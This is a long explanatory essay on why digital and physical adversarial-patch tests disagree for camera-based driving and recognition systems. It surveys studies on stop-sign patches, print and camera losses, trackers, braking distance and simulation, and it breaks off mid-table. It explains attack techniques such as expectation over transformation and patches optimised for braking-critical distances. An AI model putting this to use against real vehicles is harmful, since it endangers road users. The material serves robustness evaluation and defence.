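# What the gap between digital and physical attack tests teaches about testing the robustness of deployed AI

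## What a robustness test measures and how it can mislead

Robustness testing measures how well an AI system keeps working when something disturbs its input, such as fog, a scratched lens or a deliberate attack. Much of the research on deliberate attacks concerns systems that rely on cameras, such as driver-assistance software and robots. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. An adversarial patch is a form of adversarial example that an attacker can use in the physical world. It is a printed or pasted pattern, confined to one region of the scene, that a program has optimised to make the model err. Some patches make the model miss a real object (a hiding attack), and others make it detect an object that is not there (an appearing attack).

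Researchers can test a patch digitally or physically. In a digital test, they write the pattern directly into the image file that the model receives. In a physical test, they put the pattern in front of a camera, as a real object or a projection.

Stop signs are the classic target of physical attacks. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed full-size signs carrying printed patches. One patch made an object detector (a model that finds and labels things in a picture) miss the sign in 71.2% of frames. They then fed the measured miss rates into simulated driving software. The car still stopped for the patched sign at every speed where it stopped for a clean one.

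That 71.2% is an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. An attempt can be a frame, a trial or a whole task, and a rate per frame can't be converted into a rate per drive without knowing how the misses are distributed along the road. The rate also needs to be compared with a clean baseline, the miss rate for the sign without the patch. Beyond 20 metres, this detector missed the unpatched sign in every frame as well. Averaged over the same nine distance bands, the clean miss rate is about 66%, so the patch added roughly five percentage points. Many headline rates are reported without subtracting the baseline, but *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) does so routinely and calls the remainder "attack gain".

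### From image file to consequence

An adversarial pattern in a digital file has to keep its effect through several steps before it can make a car run a stop sign. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe the first steps as a "virtual-to-real-to-virtual" process, in which the pattern is printed and then captured by a camera, losing information both times.

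Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) printed patches on an industrial machine and measured two detectors' confidence that the target object was present. Average confidence was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with the patch in the image file and 0.90 with the same patch as a sticker. They also report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions, but that count includes even the slightest changes, so the confidence scores are better evidence. An attacker can avoid printing by projecting the pattern onto the object. The same team did this and optimised the patterns on what the camera recorded, so the optimisation took the colour errors into account. The detector failed to find a cup under the projected pattern, though it had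 found the cup with full confidence when the patch was a sticker.

In the printed-patch experiments of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the patch. Attackers compensate with expectation over transformation, a technique that optimises the patch to work on average across many random sizes, rotations and brightness levels. These simulated variations still differ from real conditions, and in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), digital imitations of brightness and patch position failed to reproduce the behaviour of real prints.

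A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture before the model receives it. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticises earlier physical attacks for assuming that optics and processing leave the pattern intact. It then exploits small differences between cameras to attack individual camera types. One attack described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, deceived a classifier under one processor setting and had no effect under others. So a test that uses the laboratory's camera instead of the product's may miss a pattern that would deceive the product, or count one that would not.

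Detectors give each object a confidence score and discard any object that scores below a threshold. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), printed patches produced a false stop sign, but its score stayed below the 0.5 threshold, so it did not count as a detection. A threshold can also magnify a small effect. If a real sign scores only 0.52 on a dim evening, a slight drop in its score is enough for the detector to discard it. Attackers often cannot inspect the target model, so they must build the patch on a substitute, called a surrogate. These transfer attacks are usually weaker against the target than against the surrogate.

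Driving software seldom acts on a single frame. A tracker links detections into a history for each object, and engineers deliberately make it slow to add or delete objects. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recommended setting for video at 30 frames per second, in which the tracker accepts a new object after 6 frames of steady detection and deletes a known one only after 60 frames without it. To erase a known sign, an attacker must therefore make the detector miss it for two seconds without a break. If frames failed independently, an attack with a 98% success rate per frame would cause 60 misses in a given 60-frame stretch only about 30% of the time. Real misses cluster, which can help or hinder the attacker depending on where the clusters fall. The tracker's slowness also prolongs the effect of errors that enter its history. Jia and colleagues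 found that a suitable detection error lasting one to three frames could mislead the tracker well after the detector had recovered.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches against complete driving programs in simulation. Some programs had controllers or GPS-based rules that overruled the misled model's steering, but attacks meant to make the car stop often worked across programs. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) found, also in simulation, that attacks that merely biased the detector did not stop the car in any of ten runs, while longer-lasting errors stopped it in up to half.

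The effect of a missed detection also depends on braking distance. In the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached the point where it had to brake, so later misses didn't matter. When the team changed only the tracker and brake settings, the violation rate for one patch ranged from 0% to 50%. Downstream software does not always compensate for missed detections, however. Patches on a pedestrian's shirt led to collisions in about 47% of their simulated runs.

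All these links operate in a closed loop, meaning that the system's actions change what its camera records next. A robot's loop can have fewer parts. Some robots are controlled by a policy, a learned function that turns observations into actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. A robot controlled by one may have no separate tracker or traffic rule to limit the effect of a bad frame, but it still has the early links. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks a VLA model, reports that a patch optimised only digitally generally loses its effect once printed.

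### Three comparisons that people run together

"It works in the lab but not in the real world" can mean at least three things. The attack may work as a digital file but fail as a physical object. It may work at component level, judged by one model's outputs, but fail at system level, judged by what the whole vehicle or robot does. Or it may work under test conditions but fail in use, where speeds, weather and cameras differ.

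Whether a test is physical, whether it covers the whole system, and how closely it resembles ordinary use can vary separately. Photographing a printed patch and running the picture through a detector is a physical test, but only at component level. Wong and colleagues tested at system level in simulation, with a computer generating the scene and the vehicle, so they didn't print anything. A physical, system-level test can still be far from ordinary use. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested patches against commercially available cars at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in the afternoon sun.

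In the stop-sign case, the researchers had already printed the patches and filmed them outdoors, and the detector did miss signs, so the case mainly shows a gap between component-level and system-level results, not a failure of physical attacks. For a long time, few people measured that gap. The review *SoK* (2022) found that only 25.4% of papers on the security of driving AI tested at system level. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%.

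### False alarms and false confidence

The evaluation gap is the difference between a test result and the corresponding result in the deployed system. It can mislead in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) name in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies. A false alarm is a failure that appears in the test but not in the real system. False confidence arises when the test misses a failure that the real system has. The paper uses these terms for simulators, but they apply equally well to other tests.

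A false alarm wastes engineering time on artefacts of the simulator, but a missed failure puts a defective product on the road, where it can harm people who may never have heard of the test. False alarms are also easier to discover, because somebody can rebuild the reported scene and try it again, whereas a missed failure leaves no scene to check.

False alarms in a robustness test can do harm, so even a cautious tester should not welcome them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that one defence that did well digitally fell behind many others against printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and so spoiled the detector's output. Anyone who installs such a filter against an attack that never works on the road introduces real detection errors to prevent ones that would not have happened.

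A single test can make a system look too vulnerable in some conditions and too safe in others. Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many positions. They compared the results with a common shortcut, which warps the flat patch on a computer and pastes it into a picture of the clean scene. The shortcut's overall error looks tolerable, with a predicted success rate of 51.72% per image against 45.26% in the photographs. But within one metre, at angles of 45 degrees or more, it predicted 59.85% where the real rate was 0.19%. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, it predicted 13.89% where the real rate was 24.70%. These errors partly cancelled in the average. Yuan and Zhang's own method, which embeds the patch in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, came within one point overall but still overestimated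 the rate in the distant, nearly head-on group, at 42.17%. The photographs are also a test, against one classifier, so these figures compare two tests rather than a test and a deployed product.

The choice of measure can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, even when the test images have no flaws. Some cars on sale store a detected sign until they have driven past it. In their study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues consider an attack that fails in every frame on one stretch of the approach and succeeds in every frame on another, for a per-frame success rate of 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, it never works on such a car, because the car stores the real sign on the stretch where the attack fails. An attack meant to make a false sign appear always works, because the car stores the false sign on the stretch where the attack succeeds.

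### How large is "the gap"?

The size of the gap between test and road results depends on how one counts, even with perfect records of both. Suppose that three cars each meet the same 100 patched signs twice, once in a test and once on the road.

| Car | Failures in test | Failures on road | Difference (points) | Road ÷ test | Signs failed only in test | Signs failed only on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
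| A | 40 | 30 | −10 | 0.75 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 | +6 | 4.0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

Car A has the largest gap in percentage points, but car B has the largest as a ratio, with four times as many failures on the road as in the test. Car C has no gap by either measure, yet its test result was wrong for ten individual signs, as many as for A and more than for B. Someone who only wants to predict how many failures C will have can rely on its test, but an engineer who wants to know which signs to fix would work on the wrong five. A buyer who uses the test results to pick the safest car would choose B, although C is safer on the road.

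Reversals like the last one occur in real data. The commercial-car study compared a hiding and an appearing attack from the same earlier paper, both built with full access to the target model. Measured per frame, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective. After the researchers allowed for stored signs in their calculation, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. Reporting measures from more than one family, such as sensor accuracy, driving behaviour and safety outcomes, would make such conflicts easier to notice, but only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped do so.

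Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. Car B's lead in the test, two failures in 100 against five, could easily be due to chance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studies printed decals meant to fool a detector that looks almost straight down from the air, has the same problem. The simulated rate was 0.121, and the physical trials could only put an upper bound of 0.133 on the real rate, so the results neither show a gap nor rule one out.

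## Printed attacks photographed by a camera

The simplest way to compare a digital attack with a physical one is to alter an image on a computer, print it, photograph the print, and run the same model on the file and the photograph. An office printer and a phone are enough. The comparison covers only the steps up to the model's output.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They attacked an image classifier, a model that gives a whole picture one label. For each attack, they printed clean and altered versions of 102 pictures, photographed the sheets by hand and cropped the pictures out of the photos. At the strongest setting, an attack could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

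The experiment compared three attacks. The fast method changes every pixel once, by the full amount allowed, in the direction that raises the model's error. The basic iterative method takes many small steps instead. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the picture.

| Attack (limit of 16 steps) | Correct labels, files | Correct labels, photographs | Destruction rate |
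|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after someone prints and photographs the altered picture, so that the model labels it correctly again. A digital attack counts as successful if the model labelled the clean picture correctly and the altered one wrongly.

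The least-likely-class attack is by far the strongest on files but the weakest on photographs. The strongest on photographs is the crude fast method, which lost almost none of its effect when printed and photographed. The model labelled about 80% of the clean photographs in the fast-method test correctly, so the attack still accounts for most of the errors. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtle patterns that printing wipes out because they depend on exact pixel values. The iterative attacks did even worse when the test used only the pictures that the model had got most confidently wrong as files, and the destruction rate for the least-likely-class method rose to 87.5%.

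An attacker who chose a method by its digital score would therefore have printed the wrong one. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found a similar reversal when they tried to hide a car from an overhead detector. In digital images, strips of pattern around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score for the presence of an object by 85.51%. In print, a patch on the roof worked better, which they attribute to the patch remaining visible.

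### How much an attack loses

With the camera half a metre away, the printed stickers that Biton and colleagues tested lowered the detectors' confidence only about a quarter as much as the same patches did in the image file, on average across five objects and two detectors. The patches were not very strong even in the image file. They pushed confidence below 0.5 for only two of the ten pairings of object and detector, and the stickers did so for none.

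Biton and colleagues also photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, and 78.26% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next, so most of the 99.34% of pixels that differed between digital and printed patches might have differed anyway. The size of the largest change is more informative, averaging 221 steps out of 255 between the digital and printed versions and about 75 between photographs of the unchanged scene. The team concludes that attackers must optimise their patches physically to be sure of success, but the experiment shows only that two off-the-shelf attacks, run at default settings, did badly in print.

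Some face login systems contain an anti-spoofing network, which checks whether the camera is filming a live person or a picture of one. Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, altered pictures of faces to pass this check, using five standard attacks at two strengths each. When given to the network as digital files, the altered pictures passed between 77% and 100% of the time. The team then displayed them on a monitor, instead of printing them, and filmed the monitor with a phone. Six of the ten success rates fell below 30%, and the highest was 42.24%.

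Anti-spoofing is unusually hard to attack because the network has learned to detect the traces a screen leaves in a photograph, and the screen adds them again each time it displays an image. The physical test was also stricter, since the picture had to pass face detection and face recognition as well, but that probably explains little of the drop. When the team later tested its own attack, more than nine in ten failures happened at the anti-spoofing check.

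### The dispute over moving cameras

Kurakin and colleagues had pointed the camera almost straight at the page, but a car approaches a sign from far away and passes it at an angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this movement made the danger from altered signs slight. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs to defeat a detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones.

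Lu and colleagues also stuck larger printed signs onto a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely erred, though it once labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames. They reasoned that a car could ignore such brief errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the clean signs too, so the comparison rests on fewer than 30 signs that it could find. The researchers acknowledged that their attack was not ideal, because it also targeted parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with stop signs. One of their results also complicates the claim that distance defeats attacks. Patterns made with the fast method against a traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres the detector found 47%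 of the signs with these patterns, compared with 67% of clean ones, but at 1.5 metres it found only 7%, compared with 30%. These patterns were coarser, so they were easier to resolve from a distance.

Above all, nobody had designed the attacks in this experiment to work from more than one view. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

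Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first posted their reply, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same month. The final version describes a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. They photographed it 100 times while walking around it, and a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. The classifier labelled an altered baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

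The reply did not fully answer the objection. Lu and colleagues were concerned with detectors, which must first find an object in a cluttered scene, and with large changes in distance. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier, and designed their objects using simulated camera distances of only 2.5 to 3.0 units. In October 2017 Lu and colleagues tested printed stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had designed to fool a classifier, and two standard detectors still recognised them. They wrote in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist", referring to patterns that could fool a detector across scales, angles and lighting.

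Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had written the July paper with a fourth researcher, produced some evidence themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They optimised a stop-sign pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching signs. All three versions they made reliably fooled the detector when inserted digitally into videos. As printed signs, two worked only occasionally. The third, which had the most extreme pattern, worked better, although the team warned that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

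Other teams soon did the same. The printed signs in *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled an off-the-shelf detector, with changes that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign, and other stickers that made it detect a stop sign where there was none. The sceptics had been right about the attacks of early 2017, but stronger attacks were possible. They were also right that a moving camera makes attacks harder. The patterns that worked were large and conspicuous, unlike the invisible changes that had made adversarial examples famous.

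*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives a different reason not to worry. Anyone who wants to hide a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes less skill than printing a pattern, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. This argument is strong for conspicuous attacks that hide a sign, but weaker for patterns that leave the sign readable to people, since someone is likely to notice a bagged sign and fix it.

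### Averaging over many views

Athalye and colleagues designed the turtle and the baseball with expectation over transformation, which they introduced in the same paper. Written out, the program's task is this:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, or the colouring of an object's surface, and $x'$ is the altered version the program is searching for. The symbol $t$ stands for one random combination of changes that can occur between the object and the model, such as rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light, camera noise or a printer's colour error. The program draws these combinations from the range $T$, and $t(x')$ is the altered object as the model would receive it in one view.

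$P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns, in that view, to the label the attacker wants. The $\mathbb{E}$ in front averages over all the views in $T$. The second term penalises visible changes. LAB is a colour scale on which equal distances look like roughly equal colour differences to people, and the double bars measure how much the altered object differs from the original in the same view. $\lambda$ sets how much success the attacker will give up to keep the change subtle.

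The logarithm heavily penalizes a pattern for views in which it fails. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each side, and another gives it 0.6 from all three. The first has an average log probability of about −3.07 and the second about −0.51, so the program selects the second, although the first does far better in a frontal test.

The program cannot check every possible view, so at each step it samples a small batch of views, works out which colour changes would improve the average result, and adjusts the colours slightly. For a solid object, it renders the object in each pose. In a fixed pose, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface plus some background, so the program can trace an error in the picture back to the colours on the surface.

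The method does not guarantee that an attack will work for views outside $T$, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. Widening $T$ generally makes the pattern more visible, because it must survive more kinds of change. Adding more kinds of change also does not always help. Woo and Lee found that including simulated weather while optimising their aerial patches did not reliably strengthen the attack and could weaken it. The method is still standard, and Yuan and Zhang describe it in 2026 as the common way to make patches physically robust.

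### A weak attack or a robust model?

When a digital attack fails in print, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been badly made for printing. Zhang and colleagues could separate these explanations in the face login study because they ran a sixth attack on the same network with the same equipment. This attack used expectation over transformation, which averaged over 2,000 randomly distorted versions of each picture. It passed every time as a file. At the stronger setting, it passed 82.5% of the time from the monitor, compared with 27% to 42% for the standard attacks with about the same amount of distortion. At the weaker setting, it passed 75% of the time, compared with 9% to 28%. For a login system that allows three attempts, the team put the average chance of at least one success above 95% at both settings. Someone who ran only the five standard attacks could have wrongly reported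 that the network resisted physical attack.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used a real printer and camera in their search for adversarial images. In each round they printed the current image, photographed it, measured the model's error on the photograph and used that error to adjust the image file. No formula describes exactly how each pixel in the file affects the photograph, so the method assumes that brightening a pixel brightens the same spot in the photograph. This assumption is accurate enough to show whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

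The test used six pictures, of which the model labelled five correctly when they were clean, both as files and as photographs. The attacks were limited to changes of at most 4 steps out of 255, which people can hardly see. After an ordinary iterative attack, the model labelled none of the six files correctly, but still labelled three of the six photographs correctly. After an attack with the printer and camera in the loop, it labelled three files and no photographs correctly. A digital test would have rated this second attack as weaker, although it was more effective on photographs.

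Six pictures, one printer and one phone can't show how often such an attack would work elsewhere. A difference of three pictures between the two methods is also weak evidence for the size of the improvement, even though the results at limits of 8 and 16 steps, with the same pictures, look similar. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute the general claim that printing and photographing protect a model from invisible changes.

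A printer's limited range of colours doesn't reliably protect the model either. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* measured which colours a printer could reproduce and restricted the optimiser to them. In simulation, the restricted patch was stronger than one free to use a uniform range of digital colours against three of six segmentation models (models that label every pixel), and weaker against some other models. Much of an attack's loss of strength in print may come from optimising it without regard to the printer.

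When a printed attack fails, the failure is therefore mainly evidence about the attack. The test covers only one pattern, found by one search, while a robust model has to withstand every pattern an attacker could print within some limit. Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for the camera, so they treated their success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could reach. A failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack does allow for the printer and camera, but it still can't prove that no working pattern exists.

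### What a high rate in photographs means

A test can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) placed a green vase behind a clear panel, stuck patches on the panel and recorded 500 frames in each of 20 arrangements of distance, position and light bulb. With one patch in the centre and the vase five inches behind the panel, the detector found the vase in 20 of the 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under an LED.

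Each patch's score was the drop in detection rate compared with no patch, averaged over all the arrangements. The best patch scored 0.54. A plain square of white paper scored 0.24, higher than one of the optimised patches, which scored 0.14. When the vase stood far behind the panel, the patches may have worked by blocking most of the camera's view of it, which any piece of paper would do. The aerial decal study guarded against this by comparing each patch with a control of the same size. In its simulated images, the optimised pattern added no more than 0.026 to the success rate against any of four detectors, and most of the raw success came from having an object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

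Papers still regularly report high success rates in physical tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success for printed patches in real scenes. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 83.3% for DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design posters that a detector misidentifies as traffic signs. That figure is the share of successful frames in video filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. It combines results for a false speed-limit sign, which worked in more than 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness, and a false stop sign, which worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

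DiffSign also transferred well. Posters designed against one detector made six others falsely detect a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames, on a sunny day with the camera facing the poster. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether the pictures contained a real sign, 21% said yes for DiffSign. Some of the detectors' errors may therefore reflect a real resemblance to a traffic sign rather than a weakness peculiar to machines.

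In these experiments, a person positions the camera, and the model's output does not affect the next picture. By contrast, a car that brakes for a false sign would approach it more slowly and see it for longer, and a robot arm that misjudges a cup would move and see the cup from a different position. Counting the frames in which an attack succeeds does not measure these effects. An attack can succeed in many frames without changing how a car drives, as with the patched stop signs at which Wang and colleagues' simulated car still stopped. Ma and colleagues ran a separate test in simulated driving to find out whether a false stop sign would make a vehicle stop.

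### People who rely on the attack

Some people hope to use these attacks to avoid surveillance. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing and eyewear meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. Two of the attacks had been tried on only one person, the largest sample was ten people, and one paper did not give a number. The wearers were often the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues. None of the papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethics approval. Several had still drawn enthusiastic press coverage, with phrases such as "invisibility cloak".

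Several of the reviewers had heard from advocates who wanted to use such techniques in dangerous situations. The review documents no case of someone being harmed, so its argument is about risk. A protester who relies on an exaggerated success rate may wear a shirt that worked in a laboratory and still be identified in the street.

More frames of the same wearer don't make up for having few wearers. Suppose a shirt hid all five of its testers perfectly. Even if the five were a random sample of the public, the shirt could still fail for up to about 45% of people, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used cardboard cut-outs to control the subject's pose and screens to control the patch, which makes a test easier to repeat but removes the differences between people. Albert and colleagues ask researchers to recruit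 wearers who differ in height, weight, body shape and skin colour, to film them from several sides, and to include the groups most exposed to surveillance.

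## Closed-loop driving tests in simulation and on a model car

Researchers need a closed-loop test to find out whether a patched sign would make a car fail to stop. Testing with a full-size car is dangerous and expensive, so most use a simulator. A few use model cars, which can leave the track at walking pace without hurting anyone.

### Why the simulated car still stopped

In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues filmed each printed sign from the driving lane, from 45 metres away to 4 metres, and divided the approach into nine distance bands. They ran a detector on at least 400 frames from each band to get a miss rate for that distance. At every frame in the simulator, a program deleted the sign from the list of detected objects with a probability equal to the miss rate at the car's distance. A tracker, a planner and a set of controllers then drove the car. The planner came from Baidu's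 Apollo driving software, and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that people use on real roads.

The team tested five pairings of patch and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The patches hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distance bands, but the car never ran the stop sign.

The main reason is braking distance. A car travelling at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres, so the tracker has to register the sign before the car gets that close. One patch hid the sign from YOLOv3, a widely used detector, in 53.1% of frames overall, but nearly all of those misses happened more than 20 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4%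 of frames, which was enough for the tracker to register it in time.

Gentler braking helps the attacker, because the car has to start braking while the sign is far away and small in the picture. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop at the harder braking rate Wang and colleagues tested and about 36 metres at the gentler one. Their patch against another detector, YOLOv5, hid the sign in 96.1% of frames at 30 to 35 metres but in only 11.8% at 20 to 25 metres. This patch made the car fail to stop in at least 20% of runs at every tracker setting with gentle braking, but in none with hard braking.

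Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional violations. If a patch made the car run the sign a quarter of the time, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no violations in ten runs.

### Designing the attack around the brakes

Wang and colleagues then asked whether a better patch could defeat the same driving software. They found two weaknesses in how earlier attackers had optimised their patches.

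The earlier attackers had trained their patches on sign sizes drawn evenly from a range. But a sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so when a car approaches at steady speed, the sign appears small for most of the approach. Wang and colleagues calculated that the number of frames in which the sign is about $s$ pixels is proportional to $1/s^2$. A car therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels as near 100. Their first change was to draw the training sizes in these proportions.

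Their second change was to optimise the patch only for what they call the system-critical range, the distances at which hiding the sign can affect whether the car stops. This range excludes distances within the braking distance, where it is too late to stop, and distances so great that the detector cannot find even a sign without a patch.

| Detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical range | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
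|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

The arrows run from the original patch to the redesigned one. The table omits speeds at which the car did not always stop for a clean sign. For YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the redesigned patch worked only after the team also smoothed its pattern, and then in one run of ten.

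With both changes, the violation rate rose by an average of about 70 percentage points across the six combinations of detector and speed. The first change alone raised it by 20 points, and the second alone by 28.

The original result of zero was therefore largely due to the original patches. The YOLOv2 patch had almost no effect at the distances that mattered. Between 5 and 20 metres, the detector missed the clean sign in 32.5% of frames and the patched sign in 33.1%, averaged over the distance bands. The overall success rate did not show this, and it was also a poor predictor of how a new patch would perform. With only the first change, the YOLOv2 patch had a per-frame success rate of 74.2%, three points higher than the original, yet the car ran the sign in nine runs out of ten.

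Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the redesigned patches would work on a real car. The attacker also needs full access to the detector. But an attacker with that access can defeat this simulated car, so the first result did not show that the car was safe.

Newer driving systems are also vulnerable in simulation. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop success rates of 72% and 48% for attacks on the planned path of two vision-language-action driving models. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a planner's score fell by at most 3.3% under simulated patches but substantially under digital attacks. The paper attributes the small drop to the limits of using a single patch for all scenes, rather than to the planner's robustness.

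### When frames fail together

The simulation decided each frame separately, as if by tossing a weighted coin, although real misses cluster.

For the same success rate per frame, the chance that a patch hides a sign for a whole approach can vary greatly with how correlated the misses are between frames. For example, say a patch hides a sign in 60% of frames, and the camera takes 20 frames before the car has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all 20 is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. If every frame in an approach has the same outcome, the chance is 60%. If the outcome is the same within each block of five frames but independent between blocks, it is about 13%.

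With a tracker, assuming that misses are independent can make the car look less safe than it is. In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the tracker registers a new object only after four detections in a row, and scattered misses keep interrupting that count. With independent misses at 60%, four detections in a row occur within the 20 frames only about 25% of the time, so the tracker would fail to register the sign in about 75% of approaches. With perfectly correlated misses, it would fail in 60%. After the tracker has registered the sign, assuming independence makes the car look too safe, because clustering makes the long run of misses needed to delete the sign more likely.

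The study used a separate miss rate for each distance band, which accounted for the largest source of clustering, but it ignored clustering within a band. The YOLOv3 patch, for example, hid the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If the detector missed the sign in either every frame of that band or none, it would miss the sign throughout the band in about one approach in ten, and the car could reach its braking point without having registered it. Even then, ten simulated runs would show no violation 36% of the time. Replaying the filmed sequences of hits and misses, instead of using only their averages, would have kept at least some of the clusters.

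### The same tests on a model car

A simulation can model trackers and brakes correctly and still misrepresent other parts of the world, so checking it requires running the same test in simulation and in the physical world. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this using a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the car, track and camera.

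They tested three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which turn camera images directly into steering angles. The track was otherwise empty, so the car only had to stay in its lane. After training, every network could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The team then disturbed the camera images in software as the car drove. Some disturbances were corruptions, with 19 types at five strengths, including blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. Others were faint adversarial patterns, computed to push the steering left or right.

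Altogether they ran 642 one-lap tests, half of them in simulation and half on the physical car.

| Result of the lap | Corruptions, simulated | Corruptions, physical | Adversarial, simulated | Adversarial, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 | 4 | 14 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 | 28 | 22 |
| Total | 285 | 285 | 36 | 36 |

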